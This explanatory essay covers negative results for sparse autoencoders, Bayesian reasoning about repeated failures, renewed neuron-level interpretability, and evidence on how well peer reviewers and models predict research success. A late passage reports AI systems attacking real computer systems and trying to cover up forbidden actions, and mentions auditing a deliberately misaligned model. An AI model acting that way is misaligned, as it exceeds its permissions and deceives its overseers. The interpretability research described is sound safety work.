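Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a test of this kind and published the results in March 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al.). The team reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to serve the field's most ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. It looked for an objectively measurable task that other people cared about and on which autoencoders might have an advantage.

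The researchers chose the task of recognising when a user wants help doing harm, even if the user has disguised the request. They trained on about 4,000 examples and tested on 3,850 from other sources. The test examples included disguises that had not appeared in training and harmless requests that looked harmful.

The baseline, or the simpler existing method to beat, was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the request if the total is high. It learns the weights from labelled examples, and the lie detector could work in the same way. The team compared it with probes that could use only one autoencoder latent, or a handful. They expected the linear probe to do better on familiar kinds of request and the restricted probes to do better on unfamiliar ones, because a probe that can use only a few meaningful concepts is less able to learn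 accidental patterns in the training data.

The opposite happened. The team scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. Probes that used a single latent did worse. Probes that used five or more latents nearly closed the gap and were almost perfect on familiar requests, but they still transferred less well to new ones than the linear probe did.

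### Looking for the cause

The team first considered whether it had tested a poor version of the method. Its autoencoders had learned from ordinary text rather than conversations the model had written, so it retrained them on conversations. The scores improved but still didn't match the linear probe's, and variations on the retraining made little difference.

They also trained linear probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations rather than the activations themselves. This lowered the probes' scores by about 0.002 on familiar requests but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with the retrained autoencoders. The autoencoders were therefore losing information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar requests, and a better autoencoder might keep that information.

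But the idea itself might also be wrong, because the model may not represent harmful intent as a single basic concept. In that case, an autoencoder that worked as intended would have no latent for it, while a linear probe could combine many concepts into something useful. The team guessed that there were several causes, and wrote that it is "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues".

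The test was also open to doubt. The linear probe scored 0.999, so an autoencoder could at best tie with it. The result could still have favoured autoencoders, because the team would have counted a near tie as encouraging if the two methods worked in clearly different ways. The researchers had also used autoencoder latents to clean their data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. Correcting this helped the linear probes as well. The team admitted that this slightly biased the comparison against autoencoders, but thought simpler methods would probably have found the same faults.

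The team's most serious doubt, which came only in hindsight, was whether even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar requests. Researchers can save themselves trouble by asking, before they run an experiment, whether a perfect version of the method would pass it.

### Lower priority, but not useless

The team decided to explore other areas "at least for the short term", without committing to giving up on autoencoders. It said it did not think that they were useless or that nobody should work on them, but it suspected that the field had somewhat overinvested in them. The large investment had made most sense while people hoped that autoencoders would transform the rest of interpretability, which now seemed less likely.

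It also gave two possible reasons to return to autoencoders: a particularly important and tractable question to answer with them, or significant progress on their main faults. For anyone who continued, it recommended taking a known fault, finding its cause, changing the method and checking that the fault had shrunk. Its example was Matryoshka autoencoders, which had greatly reduced two known faults through a small change to the training objective.

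Outsiders can act on a decision stated this way. A student with an idea for fixing one of the faults learns that the team would like to see it tried. A funder learns that the team has changed its priorities but does not claim that the direction is dead. A forum moderator who chose the post for promotion praised it partly because the team seemed well calibrated about how much its results should change its views.

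### Would a perfect version have passed?

Sam Marks, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, objected that the experiment had little bearing on the claims at issue. The team had described it as evidence about whether autoencoders represent concepts crisply and completely break down a model's activity. Marks replied that even if autoencoders did both perfectly, probes restricted to a few latents still might not do much better on new data than ordinary linear probes. In his view the team had tested a claim about classifiers rather than autoencoders, namely that a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts. He thought that might have been true and was glad somebody had checked.

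Marks would have accepted a test in which people read the descriptions of the latents and chose which ones a classifier could use. He and his colleagues had earlier used this method to remove gender bias from a classifier without labelled data that isolated gender. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words worked well on the same task. Marks conceded that this showed the task was easier than he had thought, and made him less confident that the method would work on harder ones.

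Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that the experiment was only one of his reasons. Several attempts at practical tasks had failed, including removing dangerous knowledge from models. Researchers kept finding new faults, such as missing concepts and latents that often failed to respond when they should. The few successes seemed niche or contrived, or involved discovering things rather than performing tasks. Nanda argued that if autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, good uses would have been easier to find. He admitted that it was awkward to announce a verdict based on many results alongside just one of them, and said that his team disagreed about how much that experiment should count.

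Marks accepted most of these reasons but thought that some counted against more than autoencoders. Reproducing activations badly is a fault specific to autoencoders, but if an ordinary classifier beats an autoencoder at a task, the result suggests that interpretability as a whole is less necessary for that task, and other interpretability tools should look less promising too. A reviewer who writes "this method failed" should therefore check whether the result also makes the alternatives they would recommend less likely to work.

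Marks and the team also disagreed about which tasks matter. He attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems nobody anticipated. He saw more value in controlling how a model reasons when nobody can collect data that separate good reasoning from bad. One of his examples was distinguishing a mechanism that reports what the model believes from one that reports what people believe, which is the problem with the lie detector. A commenter doubted that such cases would come up much in practice, since people could put the same effort into collecting better data, as the lie detector's second reviewer suggested.

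### How negative results add up

Nanda's reply depends on many weak results adding up to a strong one. Some invented numbers show how well this works.

Suppose a funder at first thinks that a method is as likely to be useful as not. Even useful methods fail many tests, so say that a useful one gives a negative result 60% of the time and a useless one 95% of the time. After one negative result, the chance that the method is useful is:

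(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.39

This drop is small, even though the result might look decisive in a report. After four independent negative results, the 0.60 and 0.95 become 0.60⁴ and 0.95⁴, and the chance falls to 0.14. In the earlier example, the lie detector was worth continuing if its chance of success exceeded 0.25. By that standard, a project would be worth continuing after two negative results, which leave a chance of 0.29, but not after three, which leave 0.20.

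The calculation also makes Marks's objection more precise. If even a perfect autoencoder would have failed the test, a negative result is equally likely whether or not autoencoders are useful. The funder's probability should then stay at 0.5, no matter how striking the failure looks.

The results also need to be independent, and they seldom are. Suppose that all the tests use the same autoencoders. If the method is useful, there is an even chance that somebody trained these particular ones badly, in which case they fail 95% of tests, just as a useless method would. If they are well trained, they fail only 25%. A useful method still fails 60% of tests on average, so the first negative result counts as much as before. The later ones add very little:

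| Negative results | Chance that the method is useful, if the tests are independent | Chance if they all use the same autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

More failures could never push the last column below one third, because a badly built version of a useful method fails just as often as a useless method. After four failures, nearly all the remaining chance of success lies in building a better version. So the next experiment should change whatever the earlier ones had in common, and an eighth test of the same autoencoders would waste money.

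### How independent the real results were

The largest set of tests came from Kantamneni and colleagues, who collected 113 classification tasks, such as picking out front-page headlines. For each task, they chose whichever of five standard methods did best on a validation set, as a practitioner might. They then added probes built on autoencoders to the options and checked whether the final scores improved.

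Under ordinary conditions, the practitioner picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected this, because a method that relies on meaningful concepts has little advantage when data are plentiful. So they made the tasks harder by providing as few as two training examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, or mislabeling up to half the examples. Autoencoder probes beat ordinary probes on some of these tasks but didn't meaningfully improve average performance. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, ordinary probes generally did better.

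With so many tasks, an unlucky choice of task no longer plausibly explains the failure. But all 113 involved training probes, so Marks's objection applies to all of them. The study also overlaps with DeepMind's. Both used autoencoders from a public collection called Gemma Scope on versions of the same Google model, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both. But Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main experiments on a Meta model with autoencoders from another collection, and DeepMind had retrained its own, so one bad set of autoencoders can't explain all the results. The DeepMind team also pointed to negative results from other groups on removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. Those are stronger evidence than another probing study would be, because they have fewer possible causes in common with the probing results.

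Kantamneni and colleagues ran a small experiment close to the test Marks wanted. For three tasks on which autoencoders had transferred badly, they had an AI model rank the latents by relevance, based on descriptions of them. Dropping the less relevant latents raised the scores on two of the tasks by 0.024 and 0.052. This suggests that accidental patterns explain part of the failure, though two tasks are weak evidence.

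### Why successes need baselines too

In the invented example, a useful method passes 40% of tests and a useless one passes 5%. One success after four independent failures would therefore raise the chance that the method is useful from 0.14 to 0.56. A single success can outweigh several failures, so it matters whether the success is real.

Useless methods can often seem to succeed. If a test is lax enough that a useless method passes it 25% of the time, the same success raises the chance only to 0.20. Leaving out a strong baseline can make a test lax. Autoencoders looked good at finding mislabelled data and accidental patterns until Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simpler methods.

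Another mistake is never testing the method on something that contains nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance, so it found brain activity that predicted the emotional content. Several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

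A list of sensible-looking latents is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found what a model computes. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and to report how uncertain it is. Authors shouldn't take a request for a comparison with a random network as hostility, because a method that passes gives a sceptical reviewer a much better reason to change their mind.

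### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Researchers also drew different conclusions from these results because they had different goals. The ambitious position is that interpretability should fully explain what a network is doing. People who hold it assume that there is a definite truth about what the network is doing and that people can understand it. Many supporters of autoencoders hoped to use a complete and accurate list of what goes on inside a model to check that the model contains nothing dangerous. The pragmatic position is that a rough understanding is good enough if it helps with an important problem.

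In December 2025, DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to work that directly solves problems on the way to safe advanced AI. It planned to choose problems that suited its skills and to measure its progress by experiment.

The same fault can refute one position on autoencoders and matter little to another. If autoencoders are supposed to provide a complete list of a model's concepts, then missing concepts and lost information count against them, however useful they are in practice. DeepMind's team thought current autoencoders were clearly far from providing one, and wasn't sure that a true list even exists. If autoencoders are only supposed to be useful, an incomplete list is fine, but they have to beat methods that take fewer resources.

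Marks liked autoencoders but had never expected much from completeness. He thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, rough interpretability should be useful already. He agreed that people who had hoped for a complete list probably had to change their minds a lot.

The premise of DeepMind's experiment is that a tool that will eventually be very useful should already do something new. An ambitious researcher can still reject this, because a partial account of a network might be of little use until it is nearly complete. That defence is reasonable, but researchers could make it for any project at any stage, so someone who relies on it should say what progress would look like in the meantime.

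### Neurons get a second hearing

In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) supported the ambitious side by arguing that the field had been wrong to give up on individual neurons. This was unexpected because Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, had co-written some of the work that persuaded people to give up on them. If he is right, autoencoders were built to solve a problem that mostly didn't exist.

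The case against neurons also rested on negative results. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic graded the neurons of a small language model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Most people concluded that the idea of reading neurons was wrong. Cammarata now blames the poor results on flawed models and weak tools.

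Cammarata's best evidence comes from an old image model, InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements that other people had designed for better learning. In the retrained model, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If the original neurons had been hard to interpret because the model lacked room, the problem should have remained after retraining, and smaller versions should have been worse. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the neurons in the smaller ones just covered broader categories, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car.

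The evidence is looser for language models. In a preliminary audit of one open model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that seemed to mix unrelated jobs turned out to have developed from one job to the next. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. But Cammarata says the percentage depends on what counts as a single job and how many weak activations are included, and he calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

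Some researchers greeted the essay as a historic moment, but others were unimpressed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton's figure doesn't contradict Cammarata's, since someone could know what each part of a machine does and still have little idea how the machine works.

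Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic found further support in November, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output, whereas earlier work had mostly looked at what makes it fire. One neuron responds both to a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John" to the output. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Some of the old negative results may therefore have come from studying what makes neurons fire instead of what they add to the output.

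### Does the new result hold elsewhere?

Positive results can also depend on the particular version tested. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, begins with three ways neurons could have proved intractable, so readers know in advance what failure would look like. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, they might respond strongly to things that no short description covers, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when the neurons fire.

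Neurons did well on all three counts in the open model the researchers studied. For each word, the model uses only some groups of neurons, called experts. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the expert neurons, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Another model, given written descriptions of neurons, was 95% accurate at judging whether a passage had made a neuron fire or was random text.

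*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) then examined how many neurons 23 open models need if their error may rise by at most 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each word or part of a word rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even in the model Goodfire had tested, counting an expert that is always on raises the share of neurons that Goodfire's rule keeps from about 8% to 18%. A person who wanted to follow everything a large model does would therefore have to examine a great many neurons, though these results don't show that individual neurons are hard to interpret. The inneratom-ai group has not yet tested the 90% estimate.

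The return to neurons matters for autoencoders mostly because neurons are now a baseline they have to beat. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already reported in January 2026, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoders do. Neurons also come with the model, while training an autoencoder is expensive. If people can understand neurons as well, an autoencoder has to offer more than understandable latents.

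*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search does, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Autoencoders did worse than classifiers in a similar comparison in 2025, although DeepMind's autoencoder probes, unlike these neurons, had been trained on labelled examples. The neuron result still fits Marks's point that when a tool does worse than an ordinary classifier, the reason may be the task rather than the tool. Where labelled examples are available, interpretability has little to add to detection. The same neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, so steering and auditing look like better uses on which to test them.

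### When a team changes direction for other reasons

Kantamneni and Marks, who had disagreed about autoencoders, later worked together on a different tool, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One copy of a language model describes a set of activations in words, a second copy tries to reconstruct the activations from the description, and the two are trained together. In a test where AI agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than the baselines. The tool is still an autoencoder, but it compresses activations into sentences instead of a few active latents. The negative results of 2025 were evidence against sparse latents, but much weaker evidence against the broader aim of explaining activations without labelled examples.

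Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction as DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had historically focused on understanding networks fully by splitting them into interpretable parts. It now puts more weight on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey acknowledged that a complete account of networks had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving tractable.

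But most of his reasons are about which problems have become urgent. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who only read the output can miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody has to find out why. A team could move its people to these problems even if it still thought full decomposition was promising. Anyone deciding whether to fund full decomposition should treat the move as weaker evidence against it than a failed experiment, and ask the team what it would do with more staff.

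## How well reviewers predict which ideas will work

Reviewers often have to judge an idea before argument or experiment has settled whether it works, so most verdicts are partly forecasts. How much to trust these forecasts depends on whether reviewers agree with each other, whether their scores predict how a paper or grant will do later, and whether they can tell if an untested idea will work. Reviewers could agree and all be wrong, or they could be good at grading finished papers but poor at predicting the results of experiments that haven't been run.

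### The same paper before two committees

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two separate committees review the same submissions, about a tenth of the total. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about 203 of them.

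| | 2014 | 2021 | Random decisions, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% | 22.7% |

The last column shows what would happen if both committees accepted papers at random at a rate of 22.7%, their average in 2021. The reviewers did better than that, but a second committee would still have rejected about half the accepted papers. The bottom row shows that a rejected paper had an 85% chance of a second rejection, but random decisions would have given it a 77% chance because most papers get rejected.

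Fatal flaws rarely explained split decisions in the 2021 experiment. If one committee recommended accepting a paper, the conference accepted it unless the other committee had found a fatal flaw, such as an error in a major result that the authors couldn't easily fix. The organisers rejected four papers for this reason. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the conference eventually accepted both papers. In the other 197 split decisions, one committee had recommended rejection without establishing a fatal flaw. The review form didn't ask about fatal flaws, so reviewers may have missed some.

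Many of the split decisions were close. The organisers showed senior reviewers the other committee's reviews and asked why the decisions had differed. In 48% of the replies, the reviewers said that the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or close earlier work that the other had missed. On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

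Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to individual opinion. They split each score into a quality that all the paper's reviewers see, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's own view of the paper. After they removed the effect of harshness or generosity, roughly half of the remaining variation in scores came from opinions that the other reviewers didn't share.

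The shared half isn't necessarily correct either. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by counting their references would agree very well. They also see some value in inconsistent mistakes, because reviewers who all share one prejudice will reject the same kind of paper every time.

These results seem to hold beyond two years of one conference. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise in reviews at ICLR, another machine learning conference, from 2017 to 2025 without sending any paper to two committees. As a check, it simulates the NeurIPS experiments, and with three reviewers per paper the simulation matches the 2021 result.

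### Agreement about grants

Grant reviewers judge work that mostly hasn't been done yet, which is closer to judging an unfinished idea. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 real applications and found no agreement about quality in the scores or written critiques. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed.

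The reviewers also met in panels to discuss the applications. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. Afterward, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, so discussion hadn't brought the panels closer to each other. An applicant who hears that a whole panel agreed therefore learns less than it seems, because the panellists' final scores aren't independent.

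Part of the trouble was that reviewers converted criticisms into scores differently, so two who found equally many flaws could still disagree about whether to fund the work. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) quotes one of the researchers, who was surprised that each reviewer was consistent but that different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

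But Pier and colleagues used only good applications. NIH had funded some of them at once and the rest after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. Reviewers may agree about which proposals are poor and still be unable to rank the good ones. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee tested this in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, using 72 strong and weak applications to a biomedical programme, each scored by three people. Across all 72, the reliability of a single reviewer was about 0.4, where 1 means that scores differ only because the proposals do. When they looked only at the top-scoring applications, their estimates fell, sometimes to exactly zero.

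Averaging several reviewers' judgments improves reliability. If one reviewer's reliability is 0.37, the lower of the two estimates, the average of three independent reviewers has a reliability of (3 × 0.37) / (1 + 2 × 0.37), or about 0.64. This is respectable, but it applies only to the average and gives no individual reviewer a reason to be more confident in their own judgment.

The narrow range of proposals probably doesn't explain all the disagreement. When 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, half of them unfunded, agreement was still low. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites several estimates of agreement of about 0.2 for a single reviewer, but also one of 0.80. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found that reviewers for a large European fellowship scheme agreed closely even before they discussed the proposals.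 Nobody has a good explanation for these differences. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) tested factors such as reviewers' experience and expertise, using 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, but most of the effects it found were small.

More expertise doesn't obviously help. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, more expert pairs of reviewers agreed no more often than less expert pairs. Pairs agreed on whether a poor application deserved funding 81–82% of the time, but on whether a top-scoring one did only 33–35% of the time. As with the conference papers, some of the agreement about poor applications may just reflect how many applications fall below the funding line.

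### Rejected papers that did well

Reviewers who disagree can still be right more often than chance, which can be tested by comparing their scores with what happened later. In 2015, the sociologist Kyle Siler, with Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero, reported such a comparison for 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. The journals published 62, and another 757 appeared elsewhere. Manuscripts with better reviews generally received more citations, but the journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, one of them twice.

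The journals had rejected about 92% of the manuscripts that were eventually published, so 14 of those papers picked at random would all be rejects about a third of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that the journals couldn't reliably spot the most influential papers, but weak evidence that they were prejudiced against them. It is also of little use for judging reviewers, because editors had turned down 12 of the 15 most cited papers without sending them out for review. Some of those decisions may have been sensible. The editor of the *British Medical Journal* said that an excellent study could fall outside the journal's clinical focus.

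Editors seem to be poor at predicting citations. In a study presented at the Peer Review Congress, *BMJ* editors sorted manuscripts by how often they expected other researchers to cite them. Their accuracy ranged from 0.02 to 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Cortes and Lawrence followed the 2014 NeurIPS papers for seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, there was almost no correlation (0.05) between review scores and later citations. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22, which is weak but real. One rejected paper had earned more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. However, the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and this narrow range probably explains part of why the correlation among them was so low.

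*Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* found that papers rejected by one social simulation journal and later published elsewhere averaged 14 citations, compared with 34 for the journal's own articles.

The type of criticism a referee makes may matter more than the score. In *A content analysis of referees' comments*, Bornmann, Weymuth and Daniel (2010) studied manuscripts that a leading chemistry journal had rejected. Of these, 42 later appeared in another high-impact journal and 54 in a lower-impact one. Manuscripts with many criticisms of their relevance or design tended to appear in lower-impact journals. The number of criticisms of the writing, the methods and statistics, or the discussion of results made no significant difference.

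This fits the distinction between fatal and fixable flaws fairly well, because authors can rewrite a paper or redo its statistics more easily than they can change what it set out to do. But referees at the later journals may simply have shared the first referees' opinion of what was relevant, so the finding suggests which objections tend to persist without showing that they were correct.

### Two analyses of the same NIH grants

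Danielle Li and Leila Agha ran a much larger test in a 2015 paper, which Science in the Classroom reprints with notes as *Does peer review choose the best science?* They studied 137,215 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Each grant had a percentile score from 0 (best) to 100, ranking it among the applications its panel considered. They compared grants in the same field and year, and controlled for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution. A score about 10 points worse was associated with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 22% fewer papers among the most cited 0.1% of their year. Li and Agha concluded that reviewers had seen something in the proposals that the applicants' CVs didn't show.

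*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, since NIH now seldom funds anything worse. The scores explained only about 1% of the variation in these grants' productivity. If NIH could have funded only half of them and had chosen by score, a grant from the more cited half would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% in a lottery. Among grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

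The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. The average grant in the full data earned 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% drop from the average is about 43 citations, or less than a tenth of a standard deviation. This is a clear pattern over thousands of grants, and NIH might gain a good deal from it, but an individual applicant can learn almost nothing from it. A later review, *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, adds that most of the scores' predictive power comes from the top 2%, with almost none between 2% and 20%, where NIH usually has to set the funding cutoff.

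Both analyses leave out every application that NIH rejected. Suppose that reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.5 with later success across all applicants, and that scores and success both followed bell curves. Among the top-scoring 20%, the correlation would be only about 0.26, because the funder would already have rejected the proposals that were easiest to tell apart. Someone who saw only the funded grants would therefore underestimate how well reviewers predict success.

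The same calculation also works in reverse. Fang and colleagues' result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 among the top 20%, which implies roughly 0.19 among all applicants. This is only a rough estimate because citations don't follow a bell curve, but it suggests that reviewers would not predict very well even if the missing applications were included.

Adding the rejected applications to the data wouldn't fully solve the problem. A grant pays for staff and equipment, so funded projects might produce more even if NIH had picked them at random. Li and Agha left out unfunded applications for this reason, and they acknowledged that they couldn't directly test whether NIH systematically rejects proposals with high potential. They thought it unlikely, because better scores went with more influential work among the grants they could see. This assumes that the pattern continues below the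 funding cutoff, but among the 1% of funded grants with scores worse than 50, worse scores went with more citations. NIH officials had chosen these grants as exceptions, so their citations are better evidence about the officials' judgment than about typical low-scoring applications.

### What citations leave out

Most of these studies measure success by citations, which are convenient to use but don't show whether an idea was sound. Researchers cite papers to credit a method, dispute a claim or provide a standard reference. Papers that correct a mistaken idea add to its citation count, and a careful negative result may get very few citations even if it saves other researchers a year of work.

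The decision to publish also affects the citation count it is supposed to predict. As *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* explains, researchers tend to cite articles from prominent journals more. A rejected manuscript appears later and in a different journal, often after its authors have used the reviews to improve it. If it is then cited often, the reviewers may have misjudged it, or their comments may have made it better.

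Citations may partly reflect how clearly a paper is written. In the NeurIPS data, the best predictor of an accepted paper's citations was the reviewers' confidence in their reviews (a correlation of 0.25). Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers also find easier to cite.

Citations are therefore better evidence that people found a paper worth working with than that its core claim was true. A reviewer who wants to know whether a method will work can learn more from studies in which somebody tried it and measured the result.

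### Rating ideas before anyone has tried them

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out 43 ideas that experts had already rated. People wrote 19 of the ideas, and an AI system wrote the other 24. All proposed new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as safety, bias and factual accuracy. The team assigned each idea at random to a researcher interested in its topic, who spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Researchers could change details such as the data set but not the core method. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Both sets of reviewers used a scale from 1 to 10.

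| Source of ideas | Number | Average overall score before | Average overall score after | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.16 |
| AI | 24 | 5.4 | 3.4 | −0.09 |

The first reviewers preferred the AI's ideas to people's, but the AI's ideas lost their lead once people had tried them. Their scores clearly fell further, though the difference in final scores could be due to chance. The last column matters more for judging ideas, because it shows that within each group, the ideas reviewers rated highly at first were hardly more likely to do well. Ratings of how effective the methods would be predicted results no better, with correlations of 0.02 for people's ideas and 0.17 for the AI's.

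These correlations are very uncertain because they come from only 19 ideas. A measured correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true one from about −0.3 to 0.6. The final scores also came from reviewers who disagree with each other, so even a perfect forecaster wouldn't have matched them exactly. Clever prompts may also be unusually hard to judge without testing. The study gives experts little reason to trust a favourable first impression, but it doesn't show that they have no foresight.

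The reviewers' comments help explain the poor results. One wrote of an untested idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". The same reviewer called the outcome hard to predict and said the method might not work at all. This reviewer estimated V, the value of success in the rule for continuing a project, but did not estimate p, the chance of success. A high score can therefore mean only that the idea would be exciting if it worked.

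Reviewers of the finished papers noticed problems that the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked, such as missing baselines, heavy computing requirements and methods that didn't generalise. Some early enthusiasm had also depended on experiments that were too expensive to run. Six of the AI's ideas promised evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, which the researchers had to replace with automatic ones. The AI's scores still fell more when Si and colleagues excluded those six ideas.

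### Picking the better of two ideas

Choosing which of two ideas will work better should be easier than scoring one alone, because the reviewer doesn't need to decide what a given score means. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from published papers and removed the results. They counted a method as better if it had won on more of the tests in the paper.

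The researchers gave 45 of these pairs, all about language models, to 25 experts. Five experts judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it, and their majority choice was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random. Using only the best expert on each topic raised the accuracy to 60%, but the researchers could identify the best experts only after seeing the answers.

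The researchers also fine-tuned a language model, GPT-4.1, on 6,000 older pairs and let it search for earlier papers. This system was right on 64.4% of the experts' pairs and 77% of the full set of 1,585. It still performed well when the researchers tested whether it relied on shortcuts, for example by attaching the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas. It was also right on 63.6% of 33 pairs from Si and colleagues' experiment, whose results nobody had published.

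The comparison with experts deserves some caution because the gap between 48.9% and 64.4% is only seven of 45 pairs, and the researchers deliberately chose a difficult subset. The experts also saw only short summaries and couldn't question the authors or try anything out, as a real reviewer sometimes can. The 77% figure is more reliable because it comes from a much larger set, but nobody knows how experts would have done on that set.

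The untrained models' score of about 50% understates their ability. Wen and colleagues call this no better than guessing, but they showed each model every pair twice, with the order reversed, and marked it wrong if it changed its answer. A model that guessed at random each time would have scored only 25%. These models also date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains much smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, to predict which of two ideas will score higher on a particular test. Its large training set is built from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on a shared test.

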